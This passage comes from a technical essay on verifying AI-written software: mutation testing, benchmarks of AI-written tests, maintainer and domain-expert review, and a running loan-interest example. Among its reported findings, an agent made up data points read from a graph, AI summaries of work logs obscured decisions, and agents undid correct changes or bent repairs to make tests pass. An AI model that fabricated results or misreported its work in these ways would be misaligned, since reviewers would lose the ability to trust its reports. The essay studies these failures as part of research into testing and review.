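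The two sides disagree less than it seems. Kleppmann also expects the difficulty to move to the specification, but thinks writing one is much quicker than writing a proof. Whether a specification is easier to review than the code depends on the software. The loan function's specification is one line, and a lender can compare the number 365 with the agreement in a minute, however long the code is. In cryptography, researchers have spent decades settling what "secure" should mean. A company's refund policy may have so many exceptions that its specification is nearly as long as the program, so reading it saves little work.

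A proof can replace the part of review that compares the code with the specification, but someone still has to check that the specification matches what was agreed. Keles points out that well-known verified programs, such as the C compiler CompCert, earned trust through years of peer review and use by other experts, who still found bugs. An agent can now produce both a specification and a proof that the code meets it before anyone else has read either.

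## Measuring which misunderstandings a set of checks can detect

A set of checks that has never rejected a wrong program gives little reason for confidence, because it might accept anything. We can test it by running it on programs we know are wrong and counting how many it flags. We also need to run it on correct programs, since a set of checks that flags everything would catch every wrong program too. The results depend heavily on which wrong programs we choose.

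### Small faults in the code

Mutation testing uses the simplest kind of wrong program, a copy of the original with one small fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A tool makes many of these copies, called mutants, and runs the test suite on each one. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. A surviving mutant points to a missing test, unless the change doesn't affect what the program does.

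A mutation tool at Google makes five kinds of change to code, including swapping arithmetic operators and deleting blocks of statements, and shows programmers up to seven surviving mutants per file during code review. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) analysed almost 15 million of these mutants in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* They found that programmers who saw more mutants wrote more tests, and that those tests also killed later mutants.

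The mutation score gives information that simpler measures don't. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, and it doesn't measure whether the tests check the results. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found almost no correlation between coverage and mutation score (0.11). Suites with more tests tended to have lower mutation scores (−0.31).

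Mutants also resemble many real faults. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For 73% of them, tests that detected ordinary mutants also tended to detect the real fault. Another 10% needed new or stronger kinds of mutant, and 17% had no connection to mutants. A false domain model seems most likely to belong to the last group, and the sample could not have included one that nobody had noticed.

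### When the program being mutated is already wrong

Suppose a tool deletes the line that changes day 31 to day 30 in the agent's 30E/360 loan function. The mutant passes the original three tests because none of them uses a 31st. To kill it, the agent adds a test for 1 to 31 January 2025 and uses its own rule to calculate the expected interest as 96.67. The mutant returns 100.00 and fails. The new test raises the mutation score, but the agreement requires 98.63, so the suite now rejects every correct program.

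Mutation testing treats the current program as correct. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) point out in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* that the method requires a test suite that passes on the current code, which excludes the tests that would expose an existing error. They also show how an AI model can turn such an error into a test. A Java function was supposed to compare the contents of two pieces of text, but a faulty version returned "not equal" when they were stored as different types. The model wrote a test that required this wrong answer when it was given the faulty version, and one that required the right answer when it was given the corrected version.

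### Writing programs that follow a wrong rule

Testers can better measure whether checks detect misunderstandings by changing the rule instead of the code. They pick a plausible wrong rule, have someone write a whole program that follows it, and see which checks flag that program. The list of assumptions is a good first place to look for wrong rules, because for each row the tester can substitute a different unit, convention or range.

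*Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis, 2026) automated a simple form of this for 29 short exercises. One AI model changed a single word in an exercise's description, such as "even" to "odd", and GPT-3.5 wrote a program from the altered text. Tests chosen to kill these programs caught 82% of a combined set of faults, compared with 77% for tests chosen to kill mutants with small code changes. The gain is modest, but replacing random words seldom produces a rule that people actually use, and the exercises needed little domain knowledge.

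*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), which plants faults in the written instructions of AI agents, gives three criteria for seeded faults that also suit programs: a careless developer could plausibly make the mistake, the mistake matters, and a separate test confirms that it took effect. The test is needed because an AI model asked to introduce a mistake by using 30E/360 in a loan function might write one that correctly counts calendar days, and a check that accepts that function hasn't missed a mistake.

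For the loan, three wrong versions pass the original suite:

- 30E/360, the agent's function
- calendar days, but each day in a leap year counts as 1/366 of a year instead of 1/365
- 12% compounded yearly, with calendar days over 365 as the exponent

The table shows the results of running the checks from earlier sections on them and on a correct program. All four programs round to whole cents, and the generators produce enough dates to reach every case within the stated range.

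| Check | 30E/360 | 366 in leap years | Yearly compounding | Correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity, to within one cent | accepts | accepts | flags | accepts |
| Each later day costs strictly more | flags | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Moving both dates by the same number of days, within 2025 | flags | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The same, with leap-year dates included | flags | flags | accepts | accepts |
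| The year 2024 costs 1,203.29 | flags | flags | flags | accepts |

No single general rule catches all three wrong versions, but additivity and the date shift together do, provided the date shift is tested on leap years. The strict-increase test adds nothing here, because the date shift already catches 30E/360. A good rule can still miss an error because of the dates its generator produces. If a tester draws every date from 2025, the leap-year version passes the date-shift test, and the tester might conclude that the code handles leap years correctly.

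Comparing the result for 2024 with a single confirmed value, 1,203.29, catches every error in the table, although a tolerance of 20 cents would miss compounding, which gives 1,203.48. Someone has to work out the confirmed value from the agreement, and this check doesn't replace the general rules. The function that swaps the lengths of April and May also returns exactly 1,203.29 for 2024, so this check misses it, but the date shift catches it.

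The last column matters because of rounding. Interest for two days is 6.58 and for one day 3.29, which add up to 9.87, but interest for three days is 9.86. If the additivity test allowed no difference, the correct program would fail on about a quarter of random splits. The test would also flag all three wrong versions on some inputs, so its detection rate and its false alarm rate would both be 100%. One correct program is not enough to estimate a false alarm rate, and several with different designs would be better.

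The detection rates in this table are not estimates for misunderstandings in general. The three versions were chosen because they pass the original suite, so its detection rate is zero by construction. Hand-made faults may also be unrepresentative in other ways, since Andrews (2005) found that they seemed harder to detect than real ones. The table is more useful as a list of known gaps, because each "accepts" under a wrong version identifies a wrong rule that the check fails to exclude.

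*A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* requires each wrong program to break one chosen rule and keep all the others. This shows exactly which check is working, but it is less realistic because real misunderstandings seldom break only one rule. The 30E/360 function, for example, breaks two of the rules in the table.

### How AI-written tests score

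Researchers now score AI-written test suites using mutants that each violate a stated requirement. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line programs, but not the programs themselves, and asked for a complete test suite for each. Each program had about 74 mutants, which the researchers refined until 73% failed exactly one test in a reference suite.

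| Model | Tests that a correct program passes | Mutants killed | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |

The agents wrote mostly valid tests and mostly correct programs, but their tests missed about half of the errors or more. GPT-5.6 Sol's score hardly changed (38.1%) when it could also run the correct program, so unclear specifications don't explain the missed errors. The tests often left out combinations of inputs or checked the output too loosely. For example, one program produced a script for the wrong command shell. Opus 5's test checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands, so the wrong script passed.

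The combined test suites of three models killed 59% of the mutants, only a few points more than Opus 5's suite alone. This is another reason to doubt that different models make up for one another's blind spots. The specifications were also unusually complete. On 30 of the programs, GPT-5.6 Sol killed 25.5% of the mutants with the researchers' specification and 4.0% with the developers' own documentation.

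Human-designed benchmarks have similar gaps. *LoLBench* (2026), which tests agents on large software systems, made wrong solutions by altering one section of the written proposal and then changing the reference program to match. Its original tests caught 61% of 1,688 such solutions, and a strengthened set caught 96%. The 96% probably overstates how well the strengthened tests would catch other wrong solutions, because these solutions had been used to find the gaps in the original tests.

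A test suite has to accept correct programs as well as reject wrong ones. Wu and colleagues cite SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that also checks whether AI-written tests accept correct patches. In the best configuration, the tests reproduced the reported problem on 59.29% of tasks. They also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled wrong one on only 9.21% of tasks. The second standard is strict, since misjudging one patch in a large pool counts as a failure.

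### Mutants for a named concern

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system Meta uses to create mutants from a description of a concern, in this case past privacy faults. An AI model writes similar faults into existing code. The system keeps those that the current tests miss, discards any that a second model classifies as harmless, and uses a third model to write tests that catch the rest.

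ACH produced 571 new tests from 10,795 classes (units of code). 277 of the tests ran no new lines of code, so a tool that kept only tests that increased coverage would have discarded them. In trials with two messaging apps, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. A mutant designed around a specific concern, such as privacy, therefore often leads to a useful test of something else.

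The same method could start from a concern such as "counts days by the wrong convention". But ACH writes tests that pass on the existing code, to catch future mistakes. These tests would help keep a correct loan function correct, but with the 30E/360 function they would pass on the wrong convention and fail when someone corrected it.

### Whether mutation scores predict real faults

Zhao and colleagues compared mutation scores with how well tests detected real faults, using 101,123 AI-written tests for 318 Java functions. They ran 11 models in 13 settings. When the models wrote tests from the correct version of each function, the tests from settings with higher mutation scores also caught more real faults, with a correlation of 0.863. Among suites written by the same model, the correlation was weak.

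Mutation scores are therefore reasonable evidence for choosing between models, but poor evidence of whether a particular suite will catch a real fault. They are even weaker evidence when the program may contain a misunderstanding, because nobody has a correct version to start from. In that case, checking which seeded rules the suite catches seems better than comparing percentages.

### Settling disputed failures

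When a check flags a program of unknown quality, the fault may be in the program or in the check. The testing agent that Naziri and colleagues studied asks whether the failure happens again, whether real callers could supply the input, and whether the code claims to have the property. The third question is unsuitable for a domain misunderstanding, because the code may claim the wrong thing. A better procedure would be:

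1. Repeat the failure, and discard it if it came from the test equipment.
2. Confirm that the input can occur in real use.
3. Find the clause in a domain document that determines the answer.
4. If there isn't one, ask someone with the authority to decide.
5. If nobody can decide, record the case as undecided.

The effort an engineer needs to judge a behaviour change depends on how the question is asked. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guesses what could go wrong with a proposed code change, builds mutants with those faults, and writes tests that detect them. It then runs the tests on the actual change. When one fails, the system first shows the engineer a plain description of the changed behaviour, without any test code, and asks whether it was intended.

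Over about six weeks, the team sent 41 such questions. Engineers confirmed 8 faults, 4 of which would have caused serious failures. The other 33 questions took little time, because engineers could dismiss an intended change in a few minutes. The team also used AI models and fixed rules to filter out likely false alarms, which reduced human review by about 70%. The method compares new behaviour with old, so it can't detect a misunderstanding that has been in the program from the start.

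Some disputes have no answer yet. If the loan agreement said only "12% a year on the actual number of days", one program could divide by 365 in 2024 and another by 366, giving interest of 1,203.29 or 1,200.00 for the year. Neither program would be wrong until the lender and borrower settled the meaning. Counting the case as a pass would hide the question, while a fault would blame the agent for a gap in the agreement.

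### Five kinds of evidence for a patch

Wu and colleagues propose a five-part record for judging whether a patch is correct. The table applies each part to the loan function.

| Kind of evidence | What to ask about the loan function |
|---|---|
| Where the tests came from, and what the agent saw | Did the agent see the tests, or learn which ones failed, while it worked? |
| Which behaviour the tests cover | Do any of the dates fall at a month end or in a leap year? |
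| What decides the right answer | Does the expected value come from the agreement or from the agent's rule? |
| Whether the tests ran properly | Did every test finish, on the version that will go into use? |
| How people settled disagreements | Who decided that 200.00 was wrong, and from which clause? |

The record can't be reduced to a single score, because strength in one part does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a million passing runs can't compensate for expected values taken from the wrong rule.

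A test counts as seen even if the agent learned only that its patch had failed, because that result can guide the next attempt. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 21.8% of the patches that passed AI-written tests failed tests the agent had never seen. After the agent used the AI-written tests to revise its patches, more patches passed them, but 25.5% of those failed the unseen tests. The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the exact rates are out of date.

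Undecided cases stay in the record with the reasons for the disagreement, as with the 51 uncertain PatchDiff patches. Even experts often disagree about whether a patch is correct. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. In another, 16 patches that people had labelled correct failed generated tests. On closer inspection, 10 of the labels were wrong and 6 of the failures were false alarms, so neither the labels nor the tests could be trusted without checking.

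Nobody has yet measured whether two reviewers using the framework would fill in the record the same way, or whether using it leads to better decisions.

### What a run without failures shows

Statistics can say how much a long series of passes is worth, under three conditions: the inputs are independent of one another, they represent real use, and the oracle is sound, meaning that every output it accepts is right. If a program fails on a share p of real inputs, the chance that it passes n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

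(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty series of 3,000 tests would end without a failure. Hypothesis's default of 100 inputs gives a bound of about 3%.

The bound is consistent with the results of the missile experiment that Ron and colleagues repeated with coding agents. The bound for its 200 acceptance tests is 1.5%, and the worst program that passed them later failed on about 1.0% of inputs.

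The calculation is worthless if the code and the tests' expected values share an error. Suppose the agent tests its loan function on 3,000 random end dates and calculates the expected values using 30E/360. Every test passes, so the formula gives a failure rate below 0.1%. Yet for a loan that starts on 1 January 2025, the function is wrong on 99.5% of the end dates up to a year later.

If the oracle detects only a share s of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). An oracle that detects half of them doubles the bound, and running twice as many tests restores it. If the oracle shares the code's error, s is zero and no number of tests gives a bound. The table of wrong versions shows some of the rules for which s is zero. For example, the additivity check never detects the 30E/360 version.

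Missing inputs cause a different problem. If the generator leaves out a share w of real use, the program might fail on all of it, so the overall bound is:

w + (1 − w) × 3/n

When the tests omit 1% of real cases, the bound cannot fall below 1%. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans on random dates, and the tester uses only loans that start and end between 2025 and 2027. The leap-year version passes every test, but it would charge the wrong interest on loans that include days in a leap year, which are about half of all one-year loans.

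If an agent revises its program until all 3,000 tests pass, the test inputs have helped to select the program. They are no longer independent of it, so the bound no longer applies. The tester needs fresh inputs after the last change.

By the same arithmetic, a set of checks that catches all three seeded misunderstandings could still miss up to 63% of the mistakes agents make, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). This bound assumes the three are a random sample of those mistakes, which they are not, because they include only mistakes somebody thought of.

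## Review by maintainers and domain experts

People who know a subject can sometimes recognise an error that nobody thought to test for. Programmers and loan officers will tend to catch different errors, because a programmer who knows the lender's code may never have read a loan agreement, and a loan officer may understand the agreement but be unable to read the code.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

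A maintainer is a developer who decides which changes a software project accepts. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Two of them maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. The patches were for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and most had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 merged patches that human developers had written for the same tasks. METR did not tell them where any patch came from.

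The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already accepted all of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

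Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The baseline is uncertain because, with only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap also varied by project. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so some of that difference may come from that person's standards.

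These figures don't measure misunderstanding. The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure of the core function. A rejection for poor quality doesn't show whether the code reflects a correct understanding of the problem. The other two faults can result from a misunderstanding, but they can also result from ordinary slips.

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but more of its passing patches failed on core function. With Claude Opus 4, many more patches had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. Because some patches had only quality problems, these results don't show that half of all passing patches reflect a misunderstanding of the problem.

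METR cautions that the study does not show that agents are incapable of satisfying maintainers, because each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. It also notes that the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, and OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark, so the size of the gap could be quite different today.

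### How people review AI-written changes in practice

Earlier research by Beller and colleagues found that most changes resulting from code review concerned structure and documentation rather than what the program does (cited in Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026, *Same Scrutiny, More Time*).

Many AI-written changes get no visible human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had submitted to popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code. They found no recorded review for 61% of the changes. Agents alone reviewed another 23%, and a person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

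This isn't unique to AI-written changes. In projects that received both kinds, people visibly took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human ones. But about 26% of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human changes. The counts are a poor measure of how carefully people reviewed the changes, because a maintainer can read a change and accept it without commenting, and the researchers counted remarks like "thanks" as human review.

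Reviewing AI-written code also seems to take a little more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code.

Reviewers report that they are stricter with AI-written changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they decide whether to approve a change. For AI-written changes, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% would block a human-written one. Working through critical cases is a good way to find a misunderstanding if the reviewer knows the correct answers. These responses are self-reported and may not match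 what reviewers do in practice.

Experiments give some reason to doubt that extra caution leads to better checking. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% where the code was complex, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to judge thoroughness, hardly changed. The experiment did not measure whether anyone found more faults.

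In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested whether 385 participants correctly accepted or rejected a proposed code change. Participants accepted wrong changes more often when the code was more complex, while a label naming a human or an AI as the author had no clear effect. Giving reviewers something simpler to judge may therefore help them find errors more than warning them that an AI wrote the code.

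### Knowing the code and knowing the domain

A maintainer knows which other parts of a program depend on a function and which conventions the project follows. This knowledge helps little when the code breaks a rule that appears nowhere in it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives an example from American diagnosis coding. Codes from V00 to Y99 describe the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, and can never be the principal diagnosis. The rule appears in published coding guidelines, but a programmer can't infer it from the billing software. All four AI reviewers in the study missed the violation, and a human programmer with no medical billing experience probably would too. A medical coder who saw a bill with "fall from a ladder" as the principal diagnosis would notice the error immediately.

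Other reviewers know the domain but not the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a platform that handles scheduling, payroll and notes for a healthcare practice. Coding agents wrote it for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. She tried each feature in a private copy of the system before approving it, which worked well for behaviour she could see.

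The operator had more trouble with things she couldn't see. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so checks that never ran were left out of the total. She learned to distrust passing tests and had failures recreated on purpose to confirm that the tests caught them. This is a single case, so it doesn't show that her method leads to fewer faults.

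Her experience suggests that before a domain expert who cannot read code can review a program, someone has to turn its hidden assumptions into results that the expert can see and judge.

### What experts found in science, medicine and tax

An expert may also have to look beyond the document a program is based on to find a mistake. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that its team found the missing term in the tritium program described earlier through critical human review and extensive testing. Automated checks alone didn't reveal it, and comparing the code with the published paper might well not have either, because the agent had followed that paper. Without the term, the program responded wrongly to the healing of defects in the material, which a physicist can recognise as wrong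 before knowing which line of code is responsible.

In the laboratory's second case, an agent had to read measurements off a published graph. It ignored some data points, made up others and expressed no doubt about the result. The researchers eventually did the job by hand.

The agents still saved time. A developer with little knowledge of the physical model finished one case in about six hours, while a comparable case had taken an experienced contributor four to five days. The researchers warn that this was not a controlled comparison. The agents also produced more material to review and tended to make it too complicated. AI-written summaries of their working logs left out or obscured some decisions. The laboratory's rules require review by someone other than the author.

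In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat a published analysis of 7,802 eyes treated for a disease of the retina. The agent received the data but not the paper or its code. One question was how long patients took to reach a certain level of sight. With two of the three versions of Claude they tried, all six runs that started from a general description of the aims included 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. The agent had excluded values exactly at a cutoff, which the published analysis had included.

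Repeating the analysis would not have revealed this mistake, because all six runs made it. The main result would not have revealed it either, since runs with the right group and runs with the wrong one gave nearly the same median time, 2.03 to 2.04 years. When the researchers supplied a detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs used the right group. But the agent then included the number of injections in its statistical formula, although the plan excluded that variable and explained why.

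One run shows why it helps to have reviewers with different knowledge. The program split the patients' follow-up into too many intervals, which raised a measure of predictive accuracy from 0.749 to 0.867. Nothing in the reported results revealed the error, so someone had to look at the underlying table, which had 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. In the same run, the agent reported that patients who started with better sight kept good sight for a shorter time, and confidently explained this as a paradox. A clinician would question that claim without looking at any code.

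The checking took a lot of work even though the researchers had published figures to compare with. A researcher with six years' experience audited the results and read the code of every run whose figures deviated, and the published analysis's author confirmed the findings. New research has no such figures, so a reviewer would not know which runs to examine. Later tests showed that the published analysis itself broke an assumption of its statistical method and treated data from the same patient as unrelated. An expert who assumed it was correct would have approved the agent's analyses, which had the same weaknesses.

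Checking a single answer can also mislead an expert when two errors cancel. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax program released with a benchmark on legal rules. In one case, Alice can claim an exemption of $2,000 for herself and another $2,000 for her dependent father, Bob. The program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, so the $4,000 total is correct and the benchmark accepted the resulting tax. A tax adviser who checked only this case would accept it too. The adviser would notice the error in a case where Alice had no dependents, because the program would give her no exemption.

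### Putting cases to an expert

None of these studies tests a full procedure for questioning experts about AI-written software, but their findings suggest one:

1. Choose cases on which plausible rules give different answers, including boundary cases and exceptions.
2. Ask the expert for the answers before showing the program's output.
3. Show what the program's rule leads to, not its code.
4. Put the same cases to a second expert, who has not seen the first one's answers.
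5. Mix in some results that are known to be wrong, and count how many the experts flag.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system that turns law into software and relies on cases written by subject experts. Each case gives the facts about an applicant and the expected outcome, which can be "eligible", "ineligible" or "undetermined". Some cases test exceptions and rules that override other rules. The developers rerun every case whenever the rules change. The method can still miss situations that no expert thought to include.

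Asking experts for their answer before showing them the program's prevents them from just agreeing with it, but experts working alone can make mistakes, as some programmers did in the experiment by Fakhoury and colleagues. A reasonable compromise is to record the expert's answer and, if it differs from the program's, show both without saying which is which. The expert can then correct an arithmetic mistake, while the original answer stays on record.

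The expert may not need to calculate anything for the loan. Suppose the lender has an old bank statement for another loan of 10,000, made under the same agreement at 12%. The table shows the interest the statement would list under each rule.

| Rule for counting interest | 1 Jan to 1 Mar 2025 | 1 Jan to 1 Apr 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar days over 365 (the agreement) | 193.97 | 299.18 |
| The same, but over 366 in leap years | 193.97 | 298.36 |
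| 30E/360 (the agent's function) | 200.00 | 300.00 |
| Calendar days over 360 | 196.67 | 303.33 |
| 12% compounded yearly | 184.88 | 286.57 |

A single figure from early 2024 can distinguish all five rules. The figure from 2025 rules out the agent's function but doesn't show how leap years are treated, so it helps to choose the period before asking for the statement.

The statement identifies the rule, but matching it doesn't rule out mistakes in the code, since the function that swaps the lengths of April and May also returns 299.18. A statement also shows only what the lender charged. A figure of 300.00 could come from old software with the same misunderstanding, so someone would still have to read the agreement.

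When no such record exists, the tester can ask in ordinary words about a consequence of the rule, such as whether the borrower owes interest for the 31st. For the boundary error in the eye study, a tester could have asked, "This analysis leaves out 184 eyes whose values are exactly on the limit. Is that right?"

A second expert can catch errors the first missed and helps to estimate how many both missed. Suppose one expert finds six errors in a program, another finds five, and three are the same. The second expert found half of the first one's errors, so the second expert's five are probably about half of the total, which suggests ten errors. Together they found eight, leaving about two. This estimate assumes that the experts work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. Two experts who both trained in bond markets might both accept 30E/360, and the estimate would then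 be too low.

To test how well experts catch errors, the tester could mix results from the previous section's seeded wrong programs with correct ones. If an expert flags seven of ten wrong results, the measured detection rate is 70%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The tester should also count how many correct results the expert flags. Telling experts beforehand that some results are wrong is fair, but it may make them more alert than they would be in ordinary work.

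### Fatigue, deference and disagreement

Experts get tired, and agents can produce work faster than anyone can read it. Ferris and Bonilla cite a practitioner whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. According to *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, earlier studies found that physicians do not reliably catch every error in transcribed notes, and reviewing large numbers of AI-written notes may lead to fatigue and incomplete checks. There is little reason to expect software to be easier to review than notes. Asking experts about cases reduces the load, because the number of questions depends on how many rules the program follows, not on how many lines of code it has. For example, a lender needs to confirm the day count only once, even if an agent rewrites the function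 every week.

Reviewers may also be swayed by who they think wrote the code. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 Master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four security faults. After each choice, they told participants that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them choose again. In fact, AI models had written both. Some participants switched to the patch labeled as human-written, and some said the label was the reason. Most ignored the label when they explained their decisions.

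The participants in that experiment were biased against AI. A loan officer might have the opposite bias and assume that a computer counted the days correctly. In either case, it helps to hide the author until the expert has answered. It also helps to hide a senior colleague's answer until a junior reviewer has answered, because otherwise the two answers aren't independent.

Experts will still disagree. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches their own projects had accepted, partly over matters of taste. Disagreement over a number is more informative. For the loan from 1 January to 1 March 2025, one loan officer might calculate 193.97 and another 197.26 because the second also counts the day of repayment. If the loan agreement specifies whether that day counts, one of them has made a mistake and can correct it. If it doesn't, they have found a gap in the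 agreement, and asking more loan officers to vote would only show which reading is more common.

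## Letting AI models write the checks and review the code

Experts don't have time to review everything coding agents write, so some teams have other agents check it, as in the sample that Duma and colleagues examined. Models can help in several ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Twenty requests with no outside check

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested what happens when an agent's own tests are the only check. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent carries out each request in a new conversation, working on the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests grade its work on every request, but the agent never learns the result.

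On average, ten agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of chains of requests. A chain counted as complete if the final code passed every hidden test. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains, at 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 the fewest, at 39%.

Much of this drop is arithmetic. If each request fails 5% of the time, 36% of chains will get through 20 requests without a failure (0.95^20). The measured share was 39%, and the agents repaired some of the other chains before the end. A separate comparison gives better evidence that mistakes damage later work. Three agents attempted the same requests from two starting points. They failed 22% to 29% of the time when building on an undetected mistake of their own, and 6% to 14% of the time when building on the developers' code. When the agents' earlier code had passed the hidden tests, they did nearly as well on it as on the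 developers' code, so the problem was not agent-written code as such.

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but this barely helped. Of the submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. In one chain, Claude Fable 5 correctly removed the colon after a name in an output format, but the project's older tests still required it. Two requests later, while working on something else, the agent saw those tests fail and put the colon back. All 87 visible tests then passed, but the output no longer met the earlier request.

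BOBA-Bench counts code as correct if it passes the developers' tests, even if it doesn't do what users want. An AI model wrote the requests based on those tests, so agents seldom had to guess an unstated business rule. If the tests contained a wrong rule, code that followed it would count as correct.

### Tests that repeat the code's error

When an agent's program and tests share an error, asking the same agent for more tests may not help. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExecCritic* that the same oversight can affect the new tests.

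An agent's tests can also cover every stated requirement and still miss errors. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents build software in stages. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, it also passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. In 239 of those failures, the agent had started from sound code and its tests had exercised every requirement. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of these 239 failures.

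AI models write worse tests when they are shown a faulty program. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which writing tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults they detected from 25% to about 14%. Hiding the code helps somewhat. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) gave five models a business requirement without the program, and the results they expected were closer to the requirement than to the program's behaviour. But this pilot covered only ten bugs, and each requirement was taken from the developers' correction, so it included the rule the program had broken, whereas the loan request doesn't state how to count days. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that taking expected results from a written specification improved fault detection, but not enough to make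 the tests reliable.

Tao and colleagues give the two jobs to separate agents. The first writes a test from the bug report and the original code, and the system confirms that the test fails on that code. The second then repairs the code and can't change the test. The table shows how the source of the tests affected a repair agent based on a small model, Qwen-3.5-35B, on SWE-bench Verified. A test is valid if it fails on the original code and passes on the developers' repair.

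| Source of the tests | Tasks with a valid test | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| The Qwen model after training to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own tests | – | 69.4% |

Bad tests were worse than none, probably because the agent changed good repairs to satisfy them. Good tests helped less on harder tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the tests and the repairs, its solve rate rose from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-bench Pro, where a task usually involves more behaviours than one test covers.

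The agents in this system are independent only in what they see and what they can change. Both read the same bug report, and Tao and colleagues warn that the agents can misread it in the same way. Checking that the test fails on the original code would not expose a shared misreading of the loan request, because every test fails before the function exists.

### Telling the agent which technique to use

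Another option is to tell the agent how to test. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Dan Luu (2026) tried 26 versions of a prompt asking for a Rust implementation of the Zstd compression format. One version had no extra instructions. Most of the others named a technique or tool, such as property-based testing, mutation testing or Lean, and one just added "Make no mistakes". Luu ran each version 80 times at each of two effort levels, using OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol, and counted the runs that passed every hidden test.

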